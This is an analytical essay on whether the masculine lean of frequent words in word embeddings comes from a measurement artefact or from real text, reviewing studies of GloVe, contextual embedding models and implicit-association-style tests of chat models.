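Some of this skew probably comes from taking logarithms of the counts. When a count varies by chance, its average logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its average, and the gap is wider for small counts. If a feminine count is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the average logarithm is 1.04, while the logarithm of the average, 3, is 1.10. If a masculine count is equally likely to be 8 or 10, the average logarithm is 2.191, while the logarithm of 9 is 2.197. The gap is larger for the feminine count, so the score is slightly masculine. But the effect is negligible for words that occur thousands of times near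 both genders, so the skew of the most frequent words must have another source.

PMI seems to keep most of the relevant information about gender. For occupations, its correlation with the percentage of women was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both GloVe and skip-gram. For first names shared by women and men, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.75. Stereotypes about occupations are therefore in the text itself and do not depend on how embeddings handle frequency.

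PMI shows no extra masculine lean among frequent words, but this doesn't rule one out, because PMI counts only how often words occur together. If *of* had a masculine association because it appears near the same words as *he*, PMI could miss it.

PMI also can't show much of a gender lean common to nearly all frequent words. The shares of all the words near feminine reference words add up to 100%, and so do the shares near masculine ones. If the few hundred words that make up most of a text all had smaller shares near feminine words than near masculine ones, the remaining words would need much larger shares near feminine words. The way PMI is calculated therefore partly explains why frequent words show little lean.

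### How large is the artefact?

Valentini and colleagues conclude that the dependence on frequency comes from the metric and "does not originate from actual properties of the texts". The shuffled copies prove that there is a serious artefact. But meaning could still account for some of the masculine lean of frequent words in real text, because shuffled text has no meaning and so can't show what meaning adds.

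Comparing the published effect sizes would not answer this, because shuffling removes the real differences between words, which bunches their scores together and makes the band effect size larger. Suppose that frequent words average −0.04 in real text with a standard deviation of 0.08, and −0.02 in shuffled text with a standard deviation of 0.02. The effect sizes are −0.5 and −1, so the effect looks twice as large in the shuffled text, although the average is only half as far from zero. Averaging the scores over five copies exaggerates the effect size further. If the differences between words within a band were pure chance, averaging would divide their standard deviation by √5 and make the effect size about 2.2 times as large.

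A better starting point is the plain association score, averaged over a band:

share due to frequency = average score in shuffled text / average score in real text

In the invented example this gives −0.02 / −0.04 = 50%. Quigley uses a similar ratio for other properties of embeddings, and points out that it assumes additivity: frequency and meaning each contribute a fixed amount, and the two amounts add up. That assumption is doubtful here. Frequency is all there is to learn in a shuffled text, and the principal components suggest that it has less influence in a real text, where there is also meaning to learn. The shuffled score could therefore overstate the artefact.

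Quigley's results give more reason for caution, because the shares range from −87% to 129% and so can't be parts of a whole. Even a share within the normal range can mislead, since an effect of the same size in real and shuffled text can have different causes. Quigley measured how much neighboring words in skip-gram vectors have the same neighbors, and the shuffled text reproduced 91% of the amount that covariance alone (roughly, the overall spread of the vectors) did not explain. But in the shuffled vectors this came from a few hub words, the largest of them linked to about 900 others, while the largest hub in the real vectors had 74 links.

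Research on how words change their meaning has come closest to separating the effect of the measure from that of the text. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) examined a claim that frequent words change more slowly. They took five-word passages from a century of English fiction and shuffled them between decades, so that no word could show any real change. The correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.748 in the real data and −0.747 in the shuffled data, which suggests that the measure produces the entire effect. But in a regression that followed each word through the decades, frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real data and 56% in the shuffled data. A small part of the effect may therefore be real, and the same could be true of the link between word frequency and gender.

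Ethayarajh and colleagues compared skip-gram vectors with the counts behind them. They took 200 random words that occur at least 10,000 times and measured the strength of each word's gender association by how far it lies along the gender direction, the line along which feminine and masculine reference words differ most. The average strength was 0.119, and would have been 0.125 if the vectors had reproduced the counts exactly. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as *nurse*, the average was 0.450, compared with 0.253 if the vectors had matched the counts. So skip-gram strengthens stereotypes but does not make ordinary frequent words more gendered.

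This doesn't contradict the shuffled result, because the averages ignore direction and so wouldn't show a general shift towards masculine. If half the words score 0.12 towards feminine and half 0.12 towards masculine, pushing all of them 0.05 towards masculine gives strengths of 0.07 and 0.17, and the average is still 0.12. Their measure also doesn't divide by vector length, so it might avoid part of the artefact.

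Balancing the reference words would be a more direct test. The deletion experiment cuts *he* from 11.8 million occurrences to one million, skipping the most informative point, at about 3.5 million, where *he* and *she* are equally common. If frequent words still leaned masculine there, the imbalance between the two pronouns could not be the reason. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues recommend choosing reference words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the two sides match, though they note that this is hard to do for several words at once. Dropping *hers* would be an easy first step.

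The best control would probably be to shuffle only the gender in the text. A program could randomly reassign the gendered words in Wikipedia, passage by passage, while keeping *he* about three times as common as *she*. Words such as *of* and *seven* would still appear in their usual contexts, and the vectors would still capture plenty of meaning, but the gender in a passage would no longer depend on its subject. Any masculine lean that frequent words then showed would be an artefact of the measure, and any additional lean in the original text would be real.

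Without such a control, the masculine lean of words like *of* is weak evidence for a masculine default, and the estimate that about 77% of the words on a page lean masculine describes the vectors but may not describe the text. Comparisons between words of similar frequency are safer, since the artefact should move both words by about the same amount.

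## What in language and in training could tie frequency to gender?

If the measurement artefact explains only part of the link between frequency and gender, something in the text or in the training must explain the rest. Frequent words lean masculine more often than rare words do, and rare words have more extreme scores in both directions. These two patterns may well have different causes.

### Words for people

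If writers treat men as the default person, words like *person* and *someone* should be closer to words for men than to words for women. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this with fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of Common Crawl text from May 2017. They compiled 30 words for people in general, 38 for women and 36 for men, leaving out gendered words from areas with strong stereotypes, such as personal relationships and leadership. They measured how close each word for people was, on average, to each gendered list, and did the same for traits and verbs that describe people.

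| Words compared with the two lists | Number | How much closer to the men's list | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.017 | 0.47 |
| Common personality traits | 538 | 0.013 | 0.29 |
| Traits from research on gender stereotypes | 178 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Verbs for what people do | 252 | 0.011 | 0.26 |

All four groups are closer to the men's list. The effect for words that refer to people is close to medium, but much smaller than the 1.24 that earlier work found for the association of men with science and women with the arts.

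Words for women were also closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as *sympathetic*, than to traits they considered typical of men, such as *grumpy*. Words for men were about equally close to both. A masculine default predicts this asymmetry, because texts about the standard person should cover the whole range of human traits. An association score would hide the asymmetry because it is a difference.

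Bailey and colleagues got the same results with GloVe vectors and with vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes. The results also held when the researchers dropped words such as *he* that can refer to a person of unknown gender, and when they left out any single word.

Their check on word frequency is less convincing. They report that words for men were not significantly more common in the corpus than words for women, and conclude that frequency cannot explain the finding. But word counts vary so widely that the test can miss a large difference. The eight masculine reference words in the Wikipedia corpus are typically three times as common as the eight feminine ones, yet a t-test on the logarithms of their counts gives t = 1.2, well short of significance. With lists of 38 and 36 words whose counts vary as much, the men's words could be about twice as common without the test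 detecting it.

Bailey and colleagues add that a frequency difference would only make the vectors for women's words noisier, which would not push words for people towards words for men. The shuffled corpus contradicts this, because frequent words in it move closer to other frequent words whatever they mean. *People* and *someone* are very common, so the artefact could account for some of the 0.017. It explains the traits less well. Many of them, such as *unaffectionate* and *fault-finding*, are rare, and in GloVe the artefact should pull rare words towards the list with the rarer words, which is probably the feminine one.

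There is fairly good evidence of a masculine default in words about people, but this doesn't imply that frequent words in general should lean masculine. The two could be linked because words that suit almost any person or situation tend to be common. If texts about people in general are more often about men, these words would pick up a masculine association, while words used mainly about women would be more specialized and rarer. This fits the asymmetry in the traits, but Bailey and colleagues did not compare words by frequency. A useful test would compare words for people with equally common words for things, since the artefact should affect both in the same way.

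### Abstract words and verbs

Frequent words might also lean masculine because they tend to be a different kind of word, perhaps a more abstract one. Guilbeault and Desikan found a link between abstract words and masculine associations. They used human ratings of concreteness for about 40,000 words, and measured gender in their twelve models by how far each word lies along a gender direction built from five pairs such as *man* and *woman*. The link is weak, with a correlation of −0.085, so concreteness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gender scores, but it has the same direction in eleven of the twelve models.

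The link between concreteness and gender remains after controlling for frequency (−0.091), but frequency may still be linked to gender. Abstraction could explain why frequent words lean masculine only if they were more abstract, and in this vocabulary they are slightly more concrete, with a correlation of 0.17 between concreteness and frequency. Through concreteness alone, frequent words should therefore be very slightly less masculine, with a correlation of about 0.17 × −0.091 ≈ −0.015.

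Abstraction could still matter for the few hundred most common words, many of which, like *of*, are very abstract. But the effect would be small, because a word two standard deviations more abstract than average would be about 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 standard deviations more masculine.

The same figures also imply a value for frequency itself. When all variables are in standard deviations, a regression of masculine association on concreteness and frequency satisfies

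correlation with concreteness = concreteness coefficient + 0.17 × frequency coefficient

The frequency coefficient is therefore the difference between the first two columns below, divided by 0.17. A positive value means that, of two equally concrete words, the more frequent one leans more masculine.

| Model | Correlation with concreteness | Coefficient controlling for frequency | Implied frequency coefficient |
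|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (Wikipedia and news) | −0.076 | −0.137 | +0.36 |
| word2vec | −0.115 | −0.158 | +0.25 |
| fastText | −0.070 | −0.089 | +0.11 |
| BERT | −0.113 | −0.033 | −0.47 |
| Average of all twelve | −0.085 | −0.091 | +0.04 |

The values for the three static models are rough because these models lack some of the words behind the 0.17. Still, large effects in opposite directions cancel out to give an average of almost zero. Frequent words lean more masculine in the static models, even when concreteness is the same, but more feminine in BERT, an early contextual model. If the masculine lean came mainly from what people write, it should appear in all of these models. The reversal suggests that much of it depends on how a model builds its vectors.

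Grammar makes a somewhat larger difference than concreteness. Guilbeault and Desikan set aside function words (such as *of* and *because*), nouns for persons and words that are gendered by definition. Among the remaining words, verbs were on average 0.18 standard deviations more masculine than the zero point and adverbs 0.22, while nouns for physical things and other entities were 0.12 more feminine. Adjectives and nouns for events and states are also fairly abstract, but they did not lean masculine, so abstraction alone does not explain the pattern. (Caliskan and colleagues likewise found more adjectives among feminine words.)

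If frequent words include more verbs and adverbs, this could partly explain why they lean masculine. Verbs and adverbs are about 0.3 standard deviations more masculine than entity nouns, so if they replaced entity nouns in 20% of a band of frequent words, the band would become 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations more masculine. In the GloVe vectors of Caliskan and colleagues, the words ranked 101 to 1,000 are roughly 0.25 standard deviations more masculine than those ranked 10,001 to 100,000. The two studies measure gender differently, but on these numbers the difference in word types would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

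Abstract words may lean masculine partly because of the masculine default. Guilbeault and Desikan collected more than eleven million Google images for the same vocabulary and used a vision model to find and classify the faces in them. Faces appeared in 12.8% of images for the most abstract quarter of words and 10.1% for the most concrete quarter, and 67% of all faces were male. An abstract idea is hard to photograph, so a picture of it sometimes shows a person instead, usually a man. If writers also use people to illustrate abstract ideas, abstract words would become more masculine even without a belief that abstraction itself is masculine.

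### The amount of text behind each word

Rare words may have more extreme scores simply because they appear in fewer contexts in the training data, and small samples vary more.

Suppose that every word in a language has exactly the same slight masculine lean. Whenever a word occurs near a gendered word, the gendered word is masculine 55% of the time. The only difference between words is how many such occurrences the corpus contains. (The numbers in the table are odd so that there can be no ties.)

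| Occurrences near gendered words | Chance that most are masculine | Chance that at least 70% are of one gender |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 25% |
| 101 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically zero |

In this example, nearly all frequent words lean masculine, but only slightly. Rare words are more evenly divided between the genders, and many look strongly gendered. The GloVe counts of Caliskan and colleagues show the same two patterns. Yet in the example, frequency has no influence on a word's true gender association. Sampling noise and a small masculine lean shared by all words are enough to produce both patterns.

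Sampling noise can explain why rare words have stronger gender associations, but it cannot by itself explain why frequent words lean masculine. If the true masculine share were 50%, rare words would still have more extreme scores, but half the words would lean masculine at every frequency. Explaining the masculine lean among frequent words also requires a lean common to all words, which could come from a masculine default or from an artefact that moves all words in the same direction.

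The rare words in Common Crawl are probably not rare enough for this, though. In the Wikipedia corpus of 1.7 billion words, about 106,000 words occur more than about 316 times. The GloVe vectors come from almost 500 times as much text, so a word at rank 100,000 should occur there on the order of 100,000 times. Even if only one in a hundred of those occurrences were near a gendered word, there would be about a thousand of them, and the last row of the table shows almost no noise.

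However, occurrences on the web are not independent. A shop may use the same product description on thousands of pages, and together those copies contain no more information about the word than one copy does. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of independent sources than to the number of occurrences, and it could be quite small for an unusual brand name or technical term.

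Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, show that a small share of the training documents can have a large effect on measured gender bias. They estimate how removing any one document would change a WEAT score, without retraining the model each time. They applied this method to twenty years of New York Times articles, using a test of whether science words are closer to male words and arts words to female words. To check the estimates, they removed the 0.07% of articles with the largest estimated effect and retrained GloVe. This reversed the result, so that science words were closer to female words.

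When Brunet and colleagues removed articles, rare words moved most relative to the others, and the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in this movement. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their lists. By comparison, leaving word frequency out of Du and colleagues' model of how consistent gender scores are across random starting points reduced the explained variation by only about 3 percentage points.

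The 0.07% is a worst case, because Brunet and colleagues chose the articles for their effect. Removing articles at random hardly changed the score. Only 2 of 36 random removals made a significant difference, both in a smaller corpus of Simple English Wikipedia articles. But a WEAT score averages over many words, which cancels out much of the noise. Noise can affect the score of a single rare word more, because there is no averaging across words.

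Noise in a rare target word affects only that word's score, but noise in *hers* affects every target word's score, because *hers* makes up one eighth of the feminine average. If a few unusual documents shift its vector, the scores of thousands of words shift together, and averaging over more target words does not cancel the shift.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues found some direct evidence of noise using their PMI-based score. When they gave less weight to occupations with imprecise scores, the correlation between the score and the percentage of women in an occupation rose from 0.69 to 0.79. But for first names, the same weighting slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.78 to 0.75. So noise obscures some real gender differences, but not in every set of words.

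### Repetition and association in people

The psychology experiments that Caliskan and colleagues cite for the masculine default, on liking and perceived fame, are about repetition. People learn from repetition in at least two ways. They can come to prefer something because they have encountered it often, and they can come to associate it with whatever usually appears beside it. Language models also learn from repetition, but only the second of these closely resembles how word vectors form.

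Hauser and Schwarz (2022) studied that second kind of learning in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*. People rate the verb *cause* as neutral, at 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), but in ordinary English it usually comes before words like *death*, *problems* and *damage*. *Restore* is also rated nearly neutral, but it usually comes before pleasant words such as *order* and *confidence*. Hauser and Schwarz chose four verbs of each kind. They had 78 students classify clearly pleasant or unpleasant nouns as fast as they could, and showed one of the verbs for a fifth of a second before each noun.

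On average, the students classified unpleasant nouns in 659 milliseconds after verbs like *cause* and 675 after verbs like *restore*. They classified pleasant nouns in 655 milliseconds after verbs like *cause* and 629 after verbs like *restore*. Control verbs with the same ratings but no such pattern of neighboring words did not produce this effect. A second experiment, with 89 students and pictures instead of nouns, gave the same result with larger differences.

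This is good evidence that people can have associations that match a word's usual neighbors even when they rate the word itself as neutral, but weaker evidence that the neighbors cause those associations. Hauser and Schwarz used only eight such verbs and did not control which words the students had previously encountered them with, so the verbs may differ in other ways. They also tested pleasantness, not gender. The causal question is much easier to answer for word vectors, because researchers can change the text and retrain the model, as Brunet and colleagues did.

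People's word associations also resemble those in text in linking abstraction with masculinity. Guilbeault and Desikan analyzed an existing study in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for each of about 11,000 cue words. More abstract cues led to responses with more masculine scores, with an average correlation of −0.18. But the same twelve models produced those scores, so any bias in how they measure gender also affects this result.

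The analogy with liking and perceived fame is much looser, because nothing in word2vec or GloVe corresponds to finding something familiar or appealing. A person who reads about men all day may start to think of a man as the normal case, but the similarity between *of* and *he* in a shuffled corpus is only a side effect of how the programs place common words.

A model that predicts text has a closer counterpart to the effect of exposure. In the Wikipedia corpus, *he* appears 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. Based on these counts, a model choosing between the two words with no other information would predict best by giving *he* a probability of 11.8 / (11.8 + 3.5) ≈ 77%. This preference comes from repetition alone, and it could make men the default in a story about an unnamed surgeon even if the word *surgeon* had no gender association. Cosine similarity between *surgeon* and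 the gendered reference words would not reveal the preference.

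## Do today's language models show the same pattern?

Most of the evidence on word frequency comes from static embeddings such as GloVe, while today's chatbots use contextual embeddings. Chuthamsatid and colleagues came closest to repeating the original count of masculine and feminine words with newer models. One of their five models closely follows the GloVe pattern, three have a masculine majority that changes much less with frequency, and one leans feminine at every frequency.

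### Five newer embedding models

The five models are OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Google's text-embedding-004, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, Microsoft's E5-large-v2 and BGE-M3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Such models usually turn whole passages into vectors, for example so that a search engine can find text on a topic. Chuthamsatid and colleagues instead gave them single words, using 100,000 frequent words from GloVe's vocabulary list. They used the same sixteen reference words and the same effect-size measure as the GloVe study.

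The share of words that lean masculine falls from 86% of the 100 most frequent words to 54% of the 100,000 most frequent in BGE, and from 79% to 67% in Cohere's model. It hardly changes in Google's model (69% to 71%) or Microsoft's (83% to 86%). In OpenAI's model, 62% of the top 100 and 63% of the top 100,000 lean feminine. Because the larger groups include the smaller ones, the table splits the words into separate frequency bands, with GloVe for comparison.

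| Frequency rank | GloVe | BGE | Cohere | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 93% | 86% | 79% | 69% | 83% | 38% |
| 101–1,000 | 76% | 78% | 70% | 72% | 80% | 36% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 64% | 65% | 65% | 70% | 81% | 33% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 54% | 53% | 67% | 71% | 86% | 38% |

(The last BGE figure is uncertain. The study's text and chart give a masculine share of 54% for the top 100,000, but its table of effect sizes gives 46%, which would make the last band 44%. The share falls with rarity either way.)

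A masculine lean that grows with word frequency is therefore not a general property of language models. BGE shows it, Cohere's model shows a weak version among the most frequent words, and the other three models don't show it. In Microsoft's model, the rarest band of words is the most masculine.

The top row needs some caution because Chuthamsatid and colleagues removed stop words (very common words such as *of* and *because*), numbers, and words of fewer than three letters. Many of GloVe's 100 most frequent entries are of these kinds, so the two top-100 lists contain different words. But this can't explain the difference in the bottom two rows, where the masculine share falls by ten points in GloVe and doesn't fall in four of the five newer models. Those rows cover 99,000 words and would include few stop words even without the filtering.

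The ranks also come from GloVe's training text, not the newer models' training text. This is probably a minor problem for common words, which are common in any large collection of English, but a brand name ranked 80,000th could be much more or less frequent elsewhere.

### Why one model leans feminine

A model's overall lean is weak evidence about its stereotypes. Suppose four words have association scores of −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, so half lean masculine. If the masculine reference words were slightly closer to every word, and all four scores fell by 0.02, three of the four would lean masculine, but the order of the words from most masculine to most feminine would be the same.

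Comparing a group of words with the whole vocabulary removes much of this problem. Chuthamsatid and colleagues also scored 622 words that are close to the names of big technology companies in all five models. They report that these words lean masculine in three of the models, but part of that lean is each model's baseline across all words.

| Model | Masculine share of all 100,000 words | Masculine share of the technology words |
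|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 67% | 81% |
| Google | 71% | 81% |
| Microsoft | 86% | 90% |
| BGE | 54% (or 46%) | 48% |
| OpenAI | 37% | 31% |

In Cohere's and Google's models, technology words are clearly more masculine than other words. In Microsoft's model, the 90% is only four points above the model's average, although it looks like the strongest stereotype. In OpenAI's model, technology words are slightly more feminine than other words.

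Other stereotypes remain in OpenAI's model. Its strongly feminine words include groups for fashion and beauty, healthcare, and love and relationships, and its strongly masculine words include groups for American football players, programming and religious figures. But the feminine groups also include software, online shopping, delivery and place names, which suggests that much ordinary web vocabulary has shifted towards feminine associations.

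Nobody has explained why. OpenAI may have changed its training data, the model may treat isolated words oddly, or the reference words may produce an artefact that happens to point towards feminine. Outsiders can't retrain the model, so they can't run the shuffled-corpus test that exposed the artefact in GloVe. A rough substitute would be to score a few thousand invented words. If these also leaned feminine, the lean would come from the measurement rather than from anything the model has learned about women.

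Gender associations are at least as common in the newer models as in GloVe, where 48% of the top 100,000 words have at least a medium effect size toward either gender. The share is also 48% in BGE, and it is 50% in OpenAI's model, 54% in Cohere's, 56% in Microsoft's and 65% in Google's. These figures combine all 100,000 words, so they don't show whether the newer models also have weaker associations among frequent words, as GloVe does.

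### Frequency in contextual models

Frequency effects appeared in the first widely used contextual models. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied American first names in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. Women's names and the names of minority groups were rarer in the training text. The vectors of rare names changed less from one sentence to another. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting, in which the model learns a name from only a few contexts and relies on those contexts everywhere. In BERT, the rarer names of minority groups were more strongly associated with unpleasant words.

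This resembles the stronger associations of rare words in GloVe, although the bias here is about race and pleasantness. It also shows that rarity is unevenly distributed, which the GloVe counts could not show. If women's names are rarer, any problem with rare names will affect women more.

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's cosine similarities with human judgments and found that cosine makes frequent words look less similar than they are. In an earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), the same group traced such errors to differences in how the vectors of frequent and rare words are spread out.

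BERT understates the similarity between frequent words, whereas static embeddings trained on shuffled text overstate it. This might help explain why, as Guilbeault and Desikan's figures imply, frequent words lean slightly feminine in BERT. BERT would understate the similarity of *people* to *he* more than to *she*, because *he* is more common. No one seems to have tested this directly.

Work on newer models has turned from frequency to context. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that a model's representation of a first name matches the name's actual gender statistics, but that a stereotypically feminine or masculine occupation in the same sentence shifts it. One of their baselines for measuring the shift was the same sentence with *person* in place of the occupation. A more feminine representation of a name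 often made the model more likely to predict a job that mostly women do, but the link was too unreliable to use the representations to test for bias in the model's output.

Part of the difficulty is that a large model has many vectors for each word, one at every layer. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues compared bias scores from all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, with the associations in its answers across 21 stereotypes. The correlation was 0.73 at layer 13, but 0.30 and not statistically significant at the last layer, which researchers often choose because it is closest to the output. A study of word frequency in such a model could therefore get a different result at each layer, so the model's behavior is a better thing to measure.

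### From training text to output

Researchers need a model's training text to check whether its output follows that text, and companies rarely publish it. An exception is OLMo, an open model trained on Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). For *How far can bias go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often gendered words such as *she* and *him* occurred in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with feminine words than with masculine ones, led by *homemaker* at 85%.

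They then had three versions of OLMo write about the same occupations, using 23 prompts such as "On a typical day, the" followed by the occupation. The base model has learned only to continue text. The SFT version was trained further on examples of instructions and good answers, and the Instruct version also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues measured how far the gender split was from even. With two genders this comes to

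distance from an even split = |share of women − 0.5|

A distance of 0.25 means a split of 75% to 25%, whichever gender is in the majority.

| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

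The base model amplifies the imbalance in its training text, Dolma. The average split widens from about 75/25 to about 85/15, and women become even rarer. The Instruct version is, on average, as far from an even split as Dolma, but women are now the majority in most occupations. Measuring only the size of the imbalance would miss this reversal.

Further training raised the overall share of women much more than it changed how occupations rank by gender. In both tuned versions, the share of women rose least in manual jobs, so construction work is still among the most masculine occupations and care work among the most feminine. Thaler and colleagues did not examine the data used for this further training, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also found more women than expected in stories by ten models.

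Some of the amplification in the base model may come from how the words were counted. The sentence "The nurse told him to wait" adds a masculine word to the count for *nurse*, even though *him* refers to the patient. A model that continues "On a typical day, the nurse" will mostly use pronouns for the nurse. Words about other people therefore dilute the stereotypes in the Dolma counts, so a model could look more stereotyped than its training text without exaggerating them. But dilution would hide feminine stereotypes as well as masculine ones, while the base model mostly shifts away from women, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

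Because the samples are equal, at 100,000 documents each, the estimates for rare occupations are not much noisier than those for common ones. However, Thaler and colleagues did not compare rare and common occupations. OLMo's training text contains far more about teachers than about upholsterers, so if frequency affects output, the amplification should differ between them. This would be fairly easy to test, since both the model and its training text are public.

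### Sentences without gendered words

A model may also favor one gender when nothing in the sentence suggests it. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belém, Seshadri and colleagues collected sentences whose words have no strong link to either gender in the training data, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the *he* and *she* versions. They tested more than 20 models, which clearly favored one gender in about 60% to 95% of the sentences. Removing strongly gendered words from existing tests changed this result by at most 10%.

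AIhub's *are models biased on text without gender related language* (2024) gives the example "We appreciate that he's here." It explains that the result is surprising because a model should assign equal probability to the "he" and "she" versions if no word in the sentence occurs more often with one pronoun than with the other.

That holds only if the words are neutral in raw counts. Words that are neutral by PMI still occur more often near *he* if *he* is the more common pronoun, so a model could prefer *he* in such sentences for that reason alone.

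The figure of 60% to 95% counts preferences in both directions, so by itself it doesn't show a masculine default. A model that preferred *he* in half the sentences and *she* in the other half would score 100%. Pronoun frequency could explain a steady preference for *he*, but not strong preferences for *he* in some neutral sentences and *she* in others. That mixture would have to come from combinations of words or from noise.

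A single gendered word can have a large effect even when it has nothing to do with the person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences about an unnamed "someone" and asked for the person's likely gender. When the person was walking down the street, the models answered female 14.2% of the time. This rose to 34.8% when the person walked past something with a feminine association, such as a cosmetics store. Across all 124 feminine and masculine concepts, walking past had 73% of the effect of taking part, for example by shopping at the store.

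The same shift appears in next-word probabilities. In four base models, the odds of the stereotyped pronoun rise by a factor of about 1.9 on average (e^0.66) when the person in the sentence only passes by, and 2.2 (e^0.81) when the person takes part. The control sentences are not a perfect match, since even neutral concepts moved the models slightly towards feminine pronouns, but averaging feminine and masculine concepts largely cancels this out.

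We would expect this behavior from a model that learns from which words appear together. It also makes it more plausible that a small masculine lean in very common words influences output, because words can evidently affect a pronoun without describing the person. But *cosmetics* is a strongly gendered word, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak lean in *of* or *seven* has any effect.

### Implicit tests by prompt

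Researchers can't inspect the vectors inside a commercial chatbot, but they can give it a version of the Implicit Association Test. Bai and colleagues ask a model to go through a list of words and write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each. Half the words concern careers (*salary*, *office*) and half concern home and family (*wedding*, *relatives*). The score is

score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

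The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of seven sciences to boys and five of seven humanities to girls, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

GPT-4 looked almost neutral on ordinary bias tests. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to 98% of the time. It looked less neutral on the word association test. The table shows the average scores on that test for five of the eight models, using one wording of the prompt.

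| Model | Career and family | Science and humanities | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The larger models have stronger associations. A low score in a small model may only mean that it handles the task poorly. The prompt's wording also greatly affects some models' scores. With two other prompts, the career score of Llama 2 70B rose from 0.04 to 0.38 and 0.65. Bai and colleagues write that all eight models showed the science stereotype, but with the prompt used here, the confidence intervals for three of the smaller models include zero.

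This study also tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the model in which most words lean feminine. Bias in its vectors correlated at 0.76 with bias in GPT-4's answers across the 21 stereotypes, which include race, religion and health as well as gender. The comparison is indirect, since the two models may have been trained differently. Still, it fits the idea that most words can lean feminine while their order relative to each other follows stereotypes.

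The score usefully cancels out a general preference for one name, though Bai and colleagues don't discuss this. Ben may be a more common name than Julia, and a model might choose it more often for that reason alone. But a model that wrote Ben after every word would get 1 for the career words and 0 for the family words, for a score of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The test therefore measures whether a model chooses Ben more often for career words than for family words, not how often it chooses Ben overall.

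The frequency of the listed words does not cancel out in the same way. If career words were much more common than family words, and a model tended to pair common words with masculine names, the score would be positive even without a stereotype. This is unlikely to explain much, because both halves of the list contain very common words (*business* and *office*, *home* and *children*) and the larger models' scores are close to the maximum. But Bai and colleagues break their results down by model and stereotype, not by word frequency, so their results don't show whether a rare career word follows the stereotype more or less often than a common one.

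### Newer versions of the test

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, using the fifteen stereotypes that had given consistent results. They compared scores with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1, but only from 0.52 to 0.49 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it stayed at 0.46 in Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 without reasoning and its o3 scored 0.13 with it, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap. The score for the stereotype about careers and family was among those that fell most.

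Apsel and Jones then tested models on the words that Hauser and Schwarz had used with people, such as *cause* and *restore*. Reasoning did not reduce these words' unpleasant or pleasant associations. It therefore seems to weaken only associations about social groups, which developers have trained models to avoid, and not everything that a model has learned from word statistics. If common words have a slight masculine lean, reasoning might well not reduce it, because nobody would recognize a link between *seven* and men as a stereotype.

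A stricter version of the test gives much smaller effects. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) showed models one word at a time and asked which of two pairs it belonged to. In the first round, the pairs were male with career and female with family. In the second, the genders were switched. Each word has a correct answer in both rounds (*salary* is always a career word), so bias shows up as extra mistakes in the second round.

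For careers and family, the share of correct answers fell by 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 in GPT-5, where the change could easily be chance. Each round had 80 words, so these drops amount to about seven words, one word and none. The results come from a single run per model. A capable model can also get every answer right despite a strong association, just as people can sort the cards correctly even when they find it harder. Cohen and Kincaid caution that a null result does not prove neutrality, and GPT-5 might still favor Ben in a task with no correct answer.

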